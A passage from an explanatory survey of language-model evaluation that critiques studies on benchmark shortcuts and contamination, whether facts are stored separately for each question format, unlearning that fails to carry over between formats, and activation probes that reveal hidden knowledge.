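| Partial-input baseline: a classifier without the question or premise scores near chance | Cues in the remaining part that this classifier can learn | Cues that only a stronger classifier would find, or that link the question to an option |
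| Minimally changed pairs: the model gets both versions right | Reliance on what the two versions share | Memory of both versions |
| Conflicting items: the model is right where the shortcut is wrong | Reliance on that shortcut alone | Shortcuts that nobody thought of |
| Fresh private items: the model does as well as on the published ones | Memory of the published items as the main reason for the score | Cues in the writing and practice on similar items |

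Pairs of test items that differ by a minimal change work best when the evaluator gives credit only for getting both items right. If "entailment" is the correct answer to exactly one item in each pair, a model that always gives that answer gets half the items right but no complete pair. In mathematics, an evaluator can change the numbers in a word problem so that a memorised answer is wrong.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) varies the partial-input baseline by pairing each question with the options of another. A model that relies on the question should then score at chance, so one that scores above chance must be using something in the options.

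Richardson and Sabharwal (2019) wanted to know what models trained on science exams already knew about word meanings. In *What Does My QA Model Know?*, they generated five-option questions from a dictionary and from WordNet, a database that links words to definitions and to more general terms.

Richardson and Sabharwal's first condition is that weak models must fail. An early version of the dictionary questions didn't meet it, because a simple model scored 56% from the options alone, where chance is 20%. This was partly because many wrong options came from dictionary entries without example sentences. After they removed those, the model scored 32%. On questions about more general terms, an options-only classifier still scored 57%, and they never found out why.

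A good score is weaker evidence of knowledge when these baselines are high. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 77% on WordNet definitions and 71% on more general terms without any training on the probe. The best classifier that saw only the answer options scored 29% on the definitions, so RoBERTa's 77% is good evidence that it knew many of them. Its 71% on general terms is much weaker evidence, because a classifier could score 57% from the options alone.

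The other condition is that light training on the probe must not damage the model's original ability. Researchers who use activation classifiers run similar checks, called control tasks. After training on up to 3,000 definition questions, RoBERTa scored 89% on them and lost 1.3 points on its science exams. ESIM, an older type of network, scored 42% and lost 6.3 points. Richardson and Sabharwal reason that a model that learns the probe quickly, without forgetting its original task, probably had the knowledge already. This inference isn't certain, because a large model might have room to learn new things without forgetting old ones. The training can also teach a model the cues in the options, as it did with the options-only classifiers.

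### When a model fails the changed test

A lower score on changed items may mean that a model relied on a shortcut, but the changes may also have made the items harder. In one comparison, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 88% to 64% when closely related terms replaced random ones as the wrong options. Related terms require finer distinctions, so the drop shows the limits of RoBERTa's knowledge but not necessarily that it relied on a shortcut.

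Recent programming tests raise the same problem. DeepSWE has 113 tasks. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, its designers wrote them from scratch and never added them to the public projects they concern. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and zero on DeepSWE. Contamination of the older test could explain the gap, but VentureBeat also calls that test easier, so the model may have scored zero because DeepSWE was too hard for it.

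Fresh tasks also stop being fresh once people use them to compare models. The benchmark MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. In the replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Developers may have tuned both models to tasks like the originals, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. Researchers could check by testing a capable model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out. If its score fell just as far, the changed tasks would be harder.

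A model may also fail because an item demands something besides the capability being tested. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. RoBERTa scored 59% on questions that required going two steps down WordNet's hierarchy, with random wrong options, and 77% after training on 100 examples. So few examples can hardly have taught it the vocabulary, so it must have already known much of it and struggled with the form of the questions. Richardson and Sabharwal therefore treat the score before training on the examples as a lower bound on what the model knows. How well a model's training has prepared it for a test's format matters even more when evaluators compare several models.

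The same objection applies to HANS. BERT failed on every pair with swapped subject and object, although it does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had the grammatical knowledge, but training on MultiNLI hadn't taught it to use that knowledge for inference. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS.

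That improvement could come from using grammar or from memorising the templates, so they also left some types of sentence out of the training and tested BERT on those. It did well on new sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". But when the only passive sentences in the training were ones that didn't entail the hypothesis, BERT misclassified every passive sentence that did. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "no entailment".

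## Whether different tests of a fact draw on the same knowledge

BERT probably had grammatical knowledge that it used on other tests but not on HANS. Similarly, a model might complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and then label the statement "Paris is the capital of France" false. This can't happen in an ordinary database, because every query about the French capital looks up the same entry. If language models worked like databases, a right answer in one task format would be good evidence that the model could answer in any other format it had mastered, and deleting the entry would remove the fact for every format.

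In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva use "task-invariance" to mean that different tests of a fact draw on the same knowledge. They tested for it by tracking when facts appear during training, and then by looking for the parts of a model that each answer depends on.

### Whether a fact appears in every format at once

OLMo is a family of open models whose developers publish copies saved during training, called checkpoints. Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 checkpoints of an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They asked about each fact in six formats, from completing a sentence to judging a statement true or false, with ten wordings for each.

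They count a fact as retrieved in a format if the right answer's average probability is above 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is certainty. For four-option questions, this means an average probability above 70% (0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75). They count a format as mastered from the first checkpoint at which the model retrieves at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

If all formats use one store, a model that has mastered a format should retrieve a fact in it as soon as it retrieves the fact in any other. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence. For a fact f and a format t, they predict that

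E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model retrieves f in format t, E(f, other formats) is the first checkpoint at which it retrieves f in any other format, and E(t) is the checkpoint at which it masters t. For example, the model mastered multiple choice after 99,000 training steps. It should have been able to pick Paris from four options at that point or when it could first answer an open question about France's capital, whichever came later.

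The 230 facts and six formats make 1,380 pairs. Elhelo and colleagues left out 349 that couldn't be used to test the prediction, half of them because the fact had first appeared in that format. For the smaller model, the fact didn't appear in time in 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs. The figure was 50.3% for the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 changed the smaller model's figure by at most three percentage points. The larger model's figure fell to 33.5% at the strictest threshold, which also left about a third fewer pairs to test.

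A fact counts as a failure even if it appeared only one checkpoint late, or about 14,000 steps in the smaller model, so these figures don't mean that the models never learned half of the pairs. The standard for mastering a format is also low, so a model with a single store of knowledge could fail the test too. If each fact has one strength across all formats, but some formats are harder than others, the model could master a hard format by retrieving the strongest quarter of the facts, while retrieving weaker facts only in easier formats.

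### Separating the fact from the format

A statistical test by Elhelo and colleagues allows for differences in the strength of facts and the difficulty of formats. They write the logarithm of the right answer's probability, rescaled for chance, as a sum:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

In this sum, μ is the overall average, α is how well the model knows the fact, β is how easy the format is, and ε is the variation between wordings. The interaction, γ, is how much better or worse the model does on this fact in this format than α and β predict. They reason that γ should be zero if every format draws on a single store of knowledge.

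The interaction between fact and format (γ) was not zero at any checkpoint. In the final model, the interaction accounted for 23% of the variance, the fact for 35%, the format for 3% and the wording for 39%. Of the variance not due to wording, the fact accounted for 57% (0.35/0.61) and the interaction for 38%. A good result in one format is therefore evidence of a good result in another, but weaker evidence than it would be without the interaction.

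An interaction can also arise when the model has no separate stores of knowledge. When logarithms add up in this way, the ratio between two facts' probabilities must be the same in every format. Suppose a model gives the right answers to two open questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3. Showing the options might raise them to 0.95 and 0.8, a ratio of about 1.2. This change in ratio would count as an interaction, but it could happen just because no probability can exceed 1, so evidence about storage has to come from inside the model.

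### Switching off a fact in one format

A language model's layers contain neurons, which each compute a number, and attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Elhelo and colleagues looked for small sets of these parts that support one fact in one format. They used four other models, from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and included only facts that a model could reliably give in every format. They dropped sentence completion and added two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark.

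For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a mask, which marks every neuron and attention head as selected or not. The training rewards a mask for selecting parts that meet four conditions:

- The parts are necessary. Switching them off lowers the probability of the right answer to chance.
- They are sufficient. The researchers replace "France" in the question with a placeholder such as "xx", and copy in the selected parts' activations from a run with the original question. The model should then answer as if it had read "France".
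- They are specific. Neither intervention affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
- They are few.

The researchers trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others. The results for official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 are typical. Switching off the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying in the activations restored 69–102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. In the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, switching off the selected parts cut accuracy by 10–93% on the target and by no more than 2% elsewhere.

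Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a shared store with a separate reading mechanism for each format. If the model worked that way, switching off one format's reading mechanism would have damaged every fact in that format, and switching off the store would have damaged the fact in every format.

The problem with this argument is that the training penalised masks for causing those two kinds of damage. Even if a model had a shared store, the search would have avoided it and selected parts that mattered only to the target. The masks do show that the models tested have some parts that serve one fact in one format, because the masks couldn't have worked in a model that had only a shared store and general reading mechanisms. The models may also have parts that serve a fact in all formats, especially where a mask cut accuracy by only 29%. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that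 parts outside a mask may contribute to an answer.

They originally prevented masks for the same fact from selecting the same parts. Without that rule, about 5% of the neurons in either of two masks were in both, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers. The overlap is small but more than ten times what chance would produce, even though the training still discouraged it.

A model might also keep several interchangeable copies of a fact. Switching off one copy should then reduce accuracy very little, because the model could use another. The drops in accuracy show that the selected parts had no complete backup for that format. Elhelo and colleagues don't settle how many different sets of parts could support one fact, but they suggest excluding the set they found and searching again.

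All the facts in this experiment were simple relations that the models knew well. The researchers required success in every format, which excluded facts a model could retrieve in one format but not another. Different formats using separate parts of a model could plausibly explain the failures of co-emergence, but the researchers didn't test this explanation on those failures or on the models where they occurred.

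### Producing an answer and recognising one

The order in which facts appeared suggests that producing an answer is better evidence of knowledge than recognising one. When the 7-billion-parameter model could complete a sentence with a fact, the fact eventually appeared in other formats in 62–94% of cases, depending on the format. The range was 45–84% starting from open questions and 40–76% starting from filled blanks. Starting from either kind of multiple choice, it was only 3–42%, excluding the judging of statements. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that recognition requires less knowledge. A model may choose the right answer just by ruling out the other options.

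Part of the difference comes from the order in which the model mastered the formats. It mastered sentence completion after 70,000 steps and multiple choice after 99,000. A fact that first appears in multiple choice after the model has mastered completion counts as a success only if it appears in completion at the same checkpoint. The model mastered judging statements near the end of training, so facts had much longer to appear in that format. Production is probably the better predictor, but these percentages exaggerate its advantage.

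Elhelo and colleagues also found that the parts supporting recognition were harder to isolate. Their entanglement score averages three quantities: how far a mask falls short of eliminating its target, how much it affects other facts, and how much it affects other formats. A score of 0 means complete isolation. The average was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces an answer and 0.21 for those in which it chooses or judges one. A mask can score high without doing much damage elsewhere. If it cuts the target by 40% and affects other facts by 3% and other formats by 6%, the score is (0.60 + 0.03 + 0.06)/3 = 0.23, mostly because much of the target survived. The target may have survived because it depends on shared parts, which the training discourages a mask from selecting.

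### What step-by-step reasoning changes

In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovered many facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Elhelo and colleagues propose that reasoning helps partly by giving a model access to knowledge it has stored for other formats. For example, a model that fails a multiple-choice question when answering directly might, when reasoning, write out "The official language of Brazil is Portuguese" and then choose the matching option.

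They tested this by switching off the parts of the model they had found and comparing direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning. For facts about landmarks in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, switching off the parts found for a format reduced that format's accuracy by 20–72% on direct answers and by 12–30% with reasoning. Switching off the parts found for whichever other format did the most harm reduced accuracy by at most 8% on direct answers and by 11–31% with reasoning.

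Both results fit the proposal, but the first is better evidence. The researchers had trained the masks to leave direct answers in other formats intact, but hadn't trained them to protect answers that follow reasoning. Reasoning also takes many more words, and the missing parts could spoil any of them. Reasoning could therefore have suffered more even if the model wasn't looking up the fact in another format.

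### Evidence for a shared capability

If two tests measure the same capability, training a model on one should change its results on the other, and the model should start succeeding on both at about the same time. Disabling the parts of the model that one test depends on should also lower its score on the other. Evidence from disabling parts is closest to what Borsboom's causal account of validity requires, while correlations between many models' scores provide statistical evidence.

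In arithmetic, different formats do seem to rely on some of the same neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. The model solved 97% of the multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. For each format, the researchers ranked neurons in the later layers by how much they affected the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. Switching these neurons off quickly degraded arithmetic in every format, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

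Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right when written as code or words but wrong when written as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use the same mechanism, which is present but in the wrong state when the model fails. However, many of these neurons respond to the result of the calculation, so copying their activations may have just supplied the right answer. The formats could share the last stage of the calculation and differ in the earlier ones.

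Naganna and colleagues selected neurons for being shared, while Elhelo and colleagues selected parts for being specific, so each method was biased towards the kind of part it found. A fairer comparison would rank the parts separately for each test and then measure the overlap. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks that covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning.

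For each task, researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in answers and selected the top 0.1%. When they replaced those neurons' activations with values from the other problem in the pair, accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast was weakest for social reasoning, where the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%. Two tests of social reasoning may therefore have less in common than two tests of grammar.

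Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could produce some of the overlap. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but none between the kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

How specific the parts look to each task also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five smaller models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They first selected attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and with one search method, removing a task's own parts reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's parts. When they selected single neurons instead, a task's own neurons mattered far more to it than another task's did.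 But only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example were also selected for at least half of the task's examples.

The search method also affected which parts were selected. On a scale from 0 to 1, the heads and blocks that two methods selected for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while those that one method selected for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Li and Subramani may therefore have found parts in common because they used the same method. The effect of removing the parts is better evidence than the overlap, particularly if several methods give the same result.

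### What a whole benchmark depends on

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used the same approach to identify which abilities a benchmark draws on. They defined ten, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each. For every parameter in a model's blocks of neurons, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's error on those questions. They set the 1.024% with the largest estimated effect to zero and ran ten benchmarks on the altered model. They left the attention parameters unchanged because setting those to zero as well made the model incoherent.

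Their Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over chance that it loses:

(original score − altered score) / (original score − chance score)

A score of 0 means that removing the parameters didn't change performance, and a score of 1 means that performance fell to chance. On GSM8K, the highest score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.091, for long-term knowledge, while quantitative reasoning scored 0.060. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, temporal reasoning and common sense each scored 0.033, and deductive reasoning scored 0.019. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that labels like "math" and "logic" don't fully describe them.

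The general conclusion is plausible, but the order of the abilities is doubtful because the differences are small and some of the reported figures disagree. Kim and colleagues report that removing the quantitative parameters lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 74.2%. Their formula gives a score of 0.040 for that drop, but they report 0.060. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, all ten abilities scored between 0.09 and 0.13. They interpret this to mean that MBPP requires many abilities, but removing 1% of the parameters might do about that much damage whichever ability they were linked to. Removing an equal number of random parameters would help distinguish these explanations.

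The method also assumes that each diagnostic question measures the ability it is labeled with. Ten volunteers, all postgraduates or early-career researchers, matched sample questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time. This shows that people associate the questions with those abilities, but it doesn't show that a model needs the abilities to answer them. All the questions are multiple choice, so some of the selected parameters may be involved in handling that format. If a model uses different parts to pick a fact from a list of options than to produce it, the parameters that Kim and colleagues linked to long-term knowledge may not be the ones that matter most on a benchmark with open questions.

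### Facts that survive unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove private, dangerous or outdated information from a model without retraining it from scratch, a process called unlearning. If test formats don't all draw on the same stored knowledge, a model can seem to have forgotten a fact in the format developers tested but still state it in another.

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried several methods of making Llama 3 8B forget facts about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. They measured how much each method lowered the probability of the right answer in four formats. Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about a person with "I don't know". Gradient ascent trains it to make texts about the person less probable. Their own method, concept redirection, edits the model so that it processes the person's name as if it were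 someone else's.

| Method | Open question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Answer spelled out by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.1% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 19.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5% | 49.0% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| Concept redirection | 71.5% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 28.7% |

Refusal training lowered the average probability of the right option on multiple-choice questions from 71.5% to 67.4%. This drop couldn't have reached 100%, because a model that had forgotten everything would still average 25% by guessing among four options. The model lost about 9% of its advantage over chance (4.1/46.5), which is still far below the 58.1% drop on open questions.

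Much of the apparent forgetting after refusal training extended to other people, whom the model was supposed to remember. On open questions about them, the probability of the right answer fell by 48.1%. The model refused some of these questions, and Ye and colleagues suggest that it had learned to refuse a type of question rather than questions about particular facts. Concept redirection was more selective, lowering the probability for these other people by no more than 7.8% in any question format. Like refusal training, it caused less forgetting on multiple choice questions.

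Unlearning can also fail to carry over when the test includes several formats. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote two sets of questions about the same claims. They trained a model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on both. With one common method, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's accuracy on computer science claims fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the set used for unlearning, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other.

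Forgetting sometimes carried over to questions not used for unlearning in Llama 3 8B. After Paul and colleagues used another method on medical claims, the model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the questions used for unlearning and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the others. But its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%. Some of the forgetting may therefore have come from wider damage to the model, so a drop in every format doesn't by itself show that unlearning removed the intended claim.

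Similar gaps appear between text and images. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) tested a model that accepts both and reports less forgetting when the test questions were of a different kind from those used for unlearning. Matching the training format to the test format can help. *DUET* (2026) got its best results on text-continuation tests after rewriting the training questions as statements. This is useful if developers know how people will ask for the information, but someone trying to extract it can choose any format.

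The order of the answer options can make a model get a question wrong even when it still knows the answer. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reordered the options in science questions that models got wrong after unlearning. The models got 25% of these questions right in every new order, compared with 6% for a retrained model, which serves as the reference for how often this happens without unlearning. On another benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect isn't universal. Comparing unlearned and retrained models in this way helps to separate knowledge that survived unlearning from lucky guesses, which a test in the original order can't do.

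## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activations

After unlearning, a model can fail one test of a fact and pass another, and no set of test formats covers every way of asking. Researchers can instead try to read the fact directly from the model's activations, but they don't know in advance which activations carry which information. To find out, they usually train an activation classifier, which requires its own dataset.

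### How an activation classifier works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements about capitals from false ones. The researcher would take four steps:

1. Write statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France", and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. This gives a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, h.
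3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from these lists, using most of the countries.
4. Test it on the countries left out of the training.

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the classifier adjusts the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the language model. If the classifier gets 95% of the held-out statements right, the activations contain information that separates the true statements in this dataset from the false ones.

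Belinkov writes the result as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where g is the classifier, f is the original model, D_O is the original model's training data and D_P is the classifier's labelled dataset. The result therefore depends on which items are chosen, as an ordinary test score does. If most of the false statements named small towns, the classifier could learn to recognise small towns. The researcher must also already know the right answers, so the method can't reveal facts that nobody thought to ask about.

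An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. Belinkov asks whether 87.8% would be high or low. The answer depends on the accuracy of always giving the most common label, or of the same classifier trained on the activations of a model with random weights.

### What the classifier learns by itself

A classifier can score well because it has learned the task from its own training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole text, a flexible enough classifier can learn any task from those activations, given enough examples.

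They measured this with ELMo, a 2018 language model, on the task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, which it kept wherever it occurred. For example, "cat" might be labelled a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a classifier has to memorise which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

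| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear classifier with the larger network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and 21.6 points on random labels. The network's 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear classifier's 97.2%. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear classifier was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, and so to memorise its label.

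Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the model, because a classifier that can memorise labels may not have done so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task always gives a word the same label, whereas in natural language a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity seems to mislead. The paper's method scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech. That gap would make it the least selective method compared, but the paper's other results suggested that it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always comes from the classifier alone.

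*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still presents control tasks as a baseline for activation classifiers. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, such as truth. If each statement has its own random label, no classifier can use the training labels to predict the held-out ones, so every classifier will score at chance. For facts, comparing the classifier with one given only the text is more useful.

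### Information that the model may not use

Even a selective classifier shows only that the information is present. Researchers train the classifier after the language model, and nothing in the procedure tests whether the model uses the information. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where some property, such as tense, was the same in every example. The property did not help with the models' task, but a classifier could still learn to predict it from their activations.

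To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change accordingly. Elhelo and colleagues did something similar by switching off the parts of a model that supported a fact. Without such evidence, a classifier's success doesn't show that the model has even tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

### Knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones

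To compare what a model contains with what it expresses, researchers need a measure that works for both. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a scoring function ranks possible answers. For a question q, let A be the set of right answers, W the set of plausible wrong ones, and S a function that uses information from the model to give each answer a score. Then

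K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

where each pair consists of a right answer a and a wrong answer w. A K of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues call full knowledge. Random scores would give about 0.5. For a whole fact, the definition averages K over all the ways of wording the question.

A scoring function is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a higher average K than every external one, by a large enough margin to rule out chance. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external functions:

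- the probability that the model produces the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model judges the answer correct when a prompt asks it to check

Their internal function was a linear activation classifier that read the activations for the question and answer together.

They give the example of asking Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

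| Answer | Right? | Probability | Adjusted for length | Judged correct | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
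| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" outranks three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so K is 3/8. The classifier orders all eight pairs correctly, but it gives every answer, even "Volvo Buses", less than a 50% chance of being right. With a 50% cut-off, it would label all six answers wrong.

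### How much knowledge was hidden

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. For each question they took one answer from the model without randomness and sampled 1,000 more. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced it. Another language model marked the answers, and checks by hand on 1,080 of them suggested that its marking was over 99% accurate, though most answers were plainly wrong and so easy to mark. Of the answers it accepted, 91% to 100% were right, depending on the relation.

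They trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, the classifier might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject rather than which answer was right.

They ran the experiment on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, testing four relations on each. In all 12 comparisons, the classifier's K was significantly higher than that of the best external function. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, and it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always asking the model to check each answer. Llama's gap was small because this method worked particularly well for it.

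For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 tries. A stricter count included only questions where the model had produced no right answer in any form and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and came to 7.2% of all questions. The models gave no right answer to 56% of the questions, so the stricter count covers about one in eight of those (7.2/56).

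The practical gain was smaller than a 40% gap may suggest. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the reference answer.

Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question, although hidden knowledge is defined by an average over wordings. They tested only four relations, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The definition also requires the internal function to beat every possible external one, but they tried only three. A better prompt for checking answers could narrow the gap between internal and external results.

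The comparison also favours the classifier because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external functions had no training. A fairer test would use the same questions to train a combination of the external scores. Even then, a fact that a model doesn't express when answering questions may appear in its output in a more helpful context, as in the context tasks of Calderon and colleagues. The fact would then count as encoded by a purely behavioural standard.

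### When the output already contains the answer

Some knowledge looks hidden only because researchers compare a classifier with the model's final answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether the conclusion followed from the premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. The conclusion followed in half of them, but the model always answered "yes" and so scored 50%.

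An activation classifier separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument left out of its training. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. AUC resembles K, except that it compares items from different questions.

Villuri and colleagues then examined the margin, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" just before it chooses a word. The margin was always above zero, so the model always answered "yes", but the margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off for "yes" from zero to about 2.93, a value fitted on other types of argument, raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%. The classifier's AUC was only 0.076 higher than the margin's for this model and 0.008 higher for one with 8 billion parameters.

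A misplaced cut-off can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because adding a constant to every score changes neither the ranking nor K. The external functions also already used the model's output probabilities. Moreover, the output doesn't always contain nearly all the information in the activations. When Villuri and colleagues asked the small model where an ant would end up after a few moves on a grid, the classifier had an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the margin.

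Another of their findings is more relevant to *Inside-Out*. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as activation classifiers did, or better. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.947 from the visible features and 0.818 from the activations. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The answers in *Inside-Out* are mostly names, where mistakes are less visible, but a classifier given only the text would still be a useful check.

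### Cues in the classifier's dataset

The shortcuts that spoil ordinary tests can also spoil the dataset for an activation classifier. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the logic problems, a classifier still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises included. Much of its success therefore came from how plausible the conclusions were on their own.

In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could rank phrases from Augustine's Latin sermons by how closely they paralleled a given phrase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, classifiers reading a small Llama model's activations scored 0.93, while prompting Llama models scored 0.17 to 0.18. But ranking phrases by their distance from the given phrase, without a language model, scored 0.98. The prompts listed the candidates in random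 order to remove this cue, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 is poor evidence that the models recognised parallels they couldn't report. On a similar task with whole stories, classifiers and prompting both scored around 0.35.

Sometimes the dataset makes it impossible to tell whether a classifier is detecting the property being studied or a cue that accompanies it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. A classifier reading Qwen3-14B's activations told the three apart with 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance.

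Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the classifier had detected only the format. But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing all trace of the benchmark was bound to remove all trace of the kind of reasoning too. This dataset therefore can't show whether the classifier detected the format or the kind of reasoning. A dataset with all three kinds of reasoning in every format could distinguish them.

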